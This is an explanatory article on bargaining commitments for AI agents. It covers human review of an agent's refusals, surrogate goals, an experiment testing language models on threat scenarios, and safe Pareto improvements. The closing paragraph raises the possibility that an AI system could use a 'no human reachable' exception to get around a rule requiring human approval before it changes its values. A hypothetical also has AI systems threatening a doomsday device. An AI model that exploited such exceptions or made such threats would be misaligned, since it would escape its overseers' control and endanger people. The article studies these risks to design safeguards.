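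To put numbers on this, suppose that two agents who both withdraw then split the resource evenly, and two who can't withdraw get nothing.

| | Other agent can't withdraw | Other agent withdraws if demands clash |
|---|---|---|
| **You can't withdraw** | 0 each | You get 60, the other gets 40 |
| **You withdraw if demands clash** | You get 40, the other gets 60 | 50 each |

This is another game of Chicken, because an agent does better by leaving out the escape clause as long as fewer than a fifth of the others have done so.

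Giving way at random can remove the incentive to leave out the withdrawal clause. If you give way to a clashing demand only 80% of the time, an agent that can't withdraw averages 48 against you, less than the 50 it would have got with the clause. Your own average against such an agent falls from 40 to 32. Programs that can read each other's code could check for a clause like this before they choose a move, as in program equilibrium.

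### Delays, expiry dates and human review

A proposed system called Boomerang deals with agents that make commitments without knowing about each other. Each commitment stays provisional for a fixed period, such as a minute. Before that period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and the later agent may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

Suppose that one second into a game of Chicken, Alice commits to going straight. A second later, Bob makes the same commitment without having noticed hers. Ordinarily they would crash. Under Boomerang, Bob has time to learn what Alice did. He seals a decision to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers, and Alice seals a decision to keep hers. When the system opens both decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

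The delay also gives them time to find an outcome they both prefer. In the proposal's example, Alice would gain 10 by winning and Bob would lose 20 by swerving into a hedge. Bob offers to stop, declare Alice the winner and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gains 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

Boomerang still rewards whoever commits first, so agents would race to do so, though conflicting commitments would no longer have to end in a crash. Bob could also refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Alice isn't supposed to reveal her decision early, because that would pressure Bob while he can still choose. The rules let anyone who learns her decision cancel her commitment, but she might get around this by paying a trusted go-between to submit the decision she has announced. The biggest difficulty is that agents can also make commitments outside Boomerang,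 so it works only if those are harder to make or less convincing.

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken commitment can do harm, but a patient opponent can wait for it to pass. If Schelling's house buyer makes a 30-day bet that he won't pay more than $16,000, and waiting costs the seller $100 a week, the seller can wait out the bet for about $430 and then ask for $19,000. Waiting would lose him money only if the bet lasted more than 30 weeks. An expiry date weakens a commitment much less when the threat has its own deadline. For example, a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret within 24 hours can't outwait a refusal that lasts 30 days.

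How much human review weakens an AI agent's refusals depends on how much the threatener loses when a threat fails. As calculated earlier, someone who demands $100 and loses $1,000 by carrying out each refused threat needs about 91% of his targets to pay to break even. A reviewer could therefore overrule 80% of the agent's refusals and the threats would still be unprofitable. Against the gang that spends $10 on petrol, the reviewer could overrule only about 9% before the threats became profitable.

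Those figures assume that the reviewer overrules refusals at random. In practice, she is more likely to give in when a threat frightens her, so threateners will make frightening threats. They may also pressure her directly, as the seller could pressure the third party to the house buyer's bet. She would be harder to exploit if she could cancel a refusal because of a mistake, such as a false alarm or a fault in the code, but not because the consequences of refusing had become worse. Petrov made this kind of decision in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be a false alarm.

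### Surrogate goals

All the methods so far change how often an agent gives way or retaliates. A surrogate goal instead changes what a threatener threatens to do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with an example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will be just as likely to give in.

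Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, leaving the market would cost him $300, and his agent gives in to 70% of such threats.

| | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in (70%)** | Bob loses $300 | Bob loses $300 |
| **Agent refuses (30%)** | Bob loses $1,000, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
| **Bob's average loss** | $510 | $210 |

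Alice gets what she wants just as often and pays just as much when she fails, while Bob saves $300 on average. If she doesn't know about the arrangement, she still threatens him with advertisements, and he is no worse off. A never-yield policy could save Bob even more if Alice predicted it, but would cost him $1,000 whenever she failed to predict it.

On these terms, Alice has no reason to switch threats. DiGiovanni suggests giving her a small one, for example by making the agent give in to a threat to burn $100 as often as it would to a threat of advertisements costing $101. Bob could instead make his agent give in less often to the advertising threat, but then a rival who hadn't heard about the surrogate goal would run the advertisements more often.

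The plan depends on Alice believing that the agent treats the two threats alike. Once she threatens only her own money, Bob loses nothing by refusing, so he would like his agent to refuse more often. The researcher Vojta Kovarik raised this objection in 2021. For example, a caravan might promise to treat bandits' toy guns as real ones. The merchants know that nobody will get hurt, so they have a reason to commit to resisting more. The bandits will bring real guns if they foresee this. If each side thinks it committed first, the merchants resist and the bandits shoot them.

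A surrogate goal could also attract more threats, because burning your own money is legal and smearing a competitor may not be. Some people who would be ashamed to threaten Bob's business might happily threaten to burn $100. If three times as many people threatened him, he would lose $630 on average for every $510 he loses now. A surrogate goal protects Bob only if the harmless threat is as expensive, legally risky and embarrassing for the threatener as the harmful one. It also fails against a rival who wants to run the advertisements anyway because they bring in customers.

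### Can language models follow a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help to test whether AI agents can treat the two threats alike. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each and compared how often a model gave in.

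The researchers tried giving the model written instructions and fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples. In a third method, the model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, and if so, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for. It then answers the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation. This conversation leaves out the original message, so the model's answer can't rely on the fact that nobody would really get hurt. In a fourth version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

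Fine-tuning made the models' responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method did almost as well, and written instructions alone did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. For example, a model that took the goal too literally might campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

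In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt to get more varied answers. Models also often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas, as readily as to real ones. This is a more basic problem than lacking a surrogate goal, and the models needed explicit instructions to avoid it.

The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in 2024. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better. A more important limitation is that nobody played Alice, the threatener. The experiment shows that an agent can respond to two threats in almost the same way, but it didn't test whether a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

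### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The agents therefore don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in a version of Chicken where player B has a third option, conceding, which gives A 8 points and B none. B would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for B. But 8 points is more than the players' combined score in any other outcome, so both could do better if B conceded and they split the points.

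The players agree to each write "straight" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They also bind themselves in advance to act on the result as follows, with A's score first.

| What they write | Score in the original game | New score | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "straight" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
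| A "straight", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes, and A pays B 3 |
| A "swerve", B "straight" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes, and A pays B 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes, and A pays B 4 |

Each new score is halfway between the old score and 5, so nobody does worse in any row. The change also preserves the players' incentives, since in both games going straight is the better bet as long as the chance that the other player goes straight is below one in six. Players should therefore approach the new game as they would have approached the original, and do at least as well. Even if A expects B to swerve and B expects A to swerve, both have a reason to sign.

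The players can avoid crashing if they involve an outsider. They agree that B will always concede, which gives them 8 points in total. The outsider pays them a fixed price beforehand, and in return they hand over whatever exceeds their original scores. If both write "straight", they owe the outsider 26 points, which leaves them with −9 each. Otherwise they owe 2. An outsider who thinks there is a 10% chance that both will write "straight" should pay 4.4 points for this contract. Each player then ends up 2.2 points ahead of their original score, whatever happens. Because the contract replaces a crash with a very large debt, it works only for players who can afford to pay.

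Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. But payments also made it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because players can argue about who should pay, and if both insist on the version that favours them, they face the original problem again.

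### Will agents agree to them in time?

A safe improvement can also replace a war with a harmless substitute. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. Both could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will fight for control without the device. They could even agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

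Removing the device might encourage both sides to demand more, just as insurance can make people careless. Each side would want evidence that the other's demands are no higher than they would have been with the device in place. DiGiovanni describes two possible tests. An agent passes the first if it demands the same share when the other side refuses to take part. It passes the second if it would still have demanded that share had it known about the refusal before settling on its demand. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have chosen 50% had it known, passes only the first test. It is still unclear which test agents would need to pass.

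In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The proof assumes that agents commit independently, can check exactly how others would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect agents who stay out to bargain harder against them. DiGiovanni now says that one of the paper's procedures needs reworking because it offers an unconditional fallback, which encourages others to exploit it.

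Critics question the need for this research now, since AI systems powerful enough to fight such wars should be able to work out the solution themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but worries that people or early AI systems will first make crude commitments that rule that solution out. A surrogate goal, for instance, may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent has already fixed its demands, others can suspect that it set them high because it no longer had anything to lose.

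The Center's agenda therefore includes testing whether current models recommend commitments of this kind, working out when agents would want to take part, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how such tests could work. By the summer, the Center had posted a brief report on its first tests and was building a benchmark, but its *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes very limited staff as the main obstacle.

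A developer might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, a surviving system bound by this rule could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so might prevent much more destruction. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human. The developer would have to word the exception carefully, because a system that decides for itself when nobody is reachable could use it to get around the rule.
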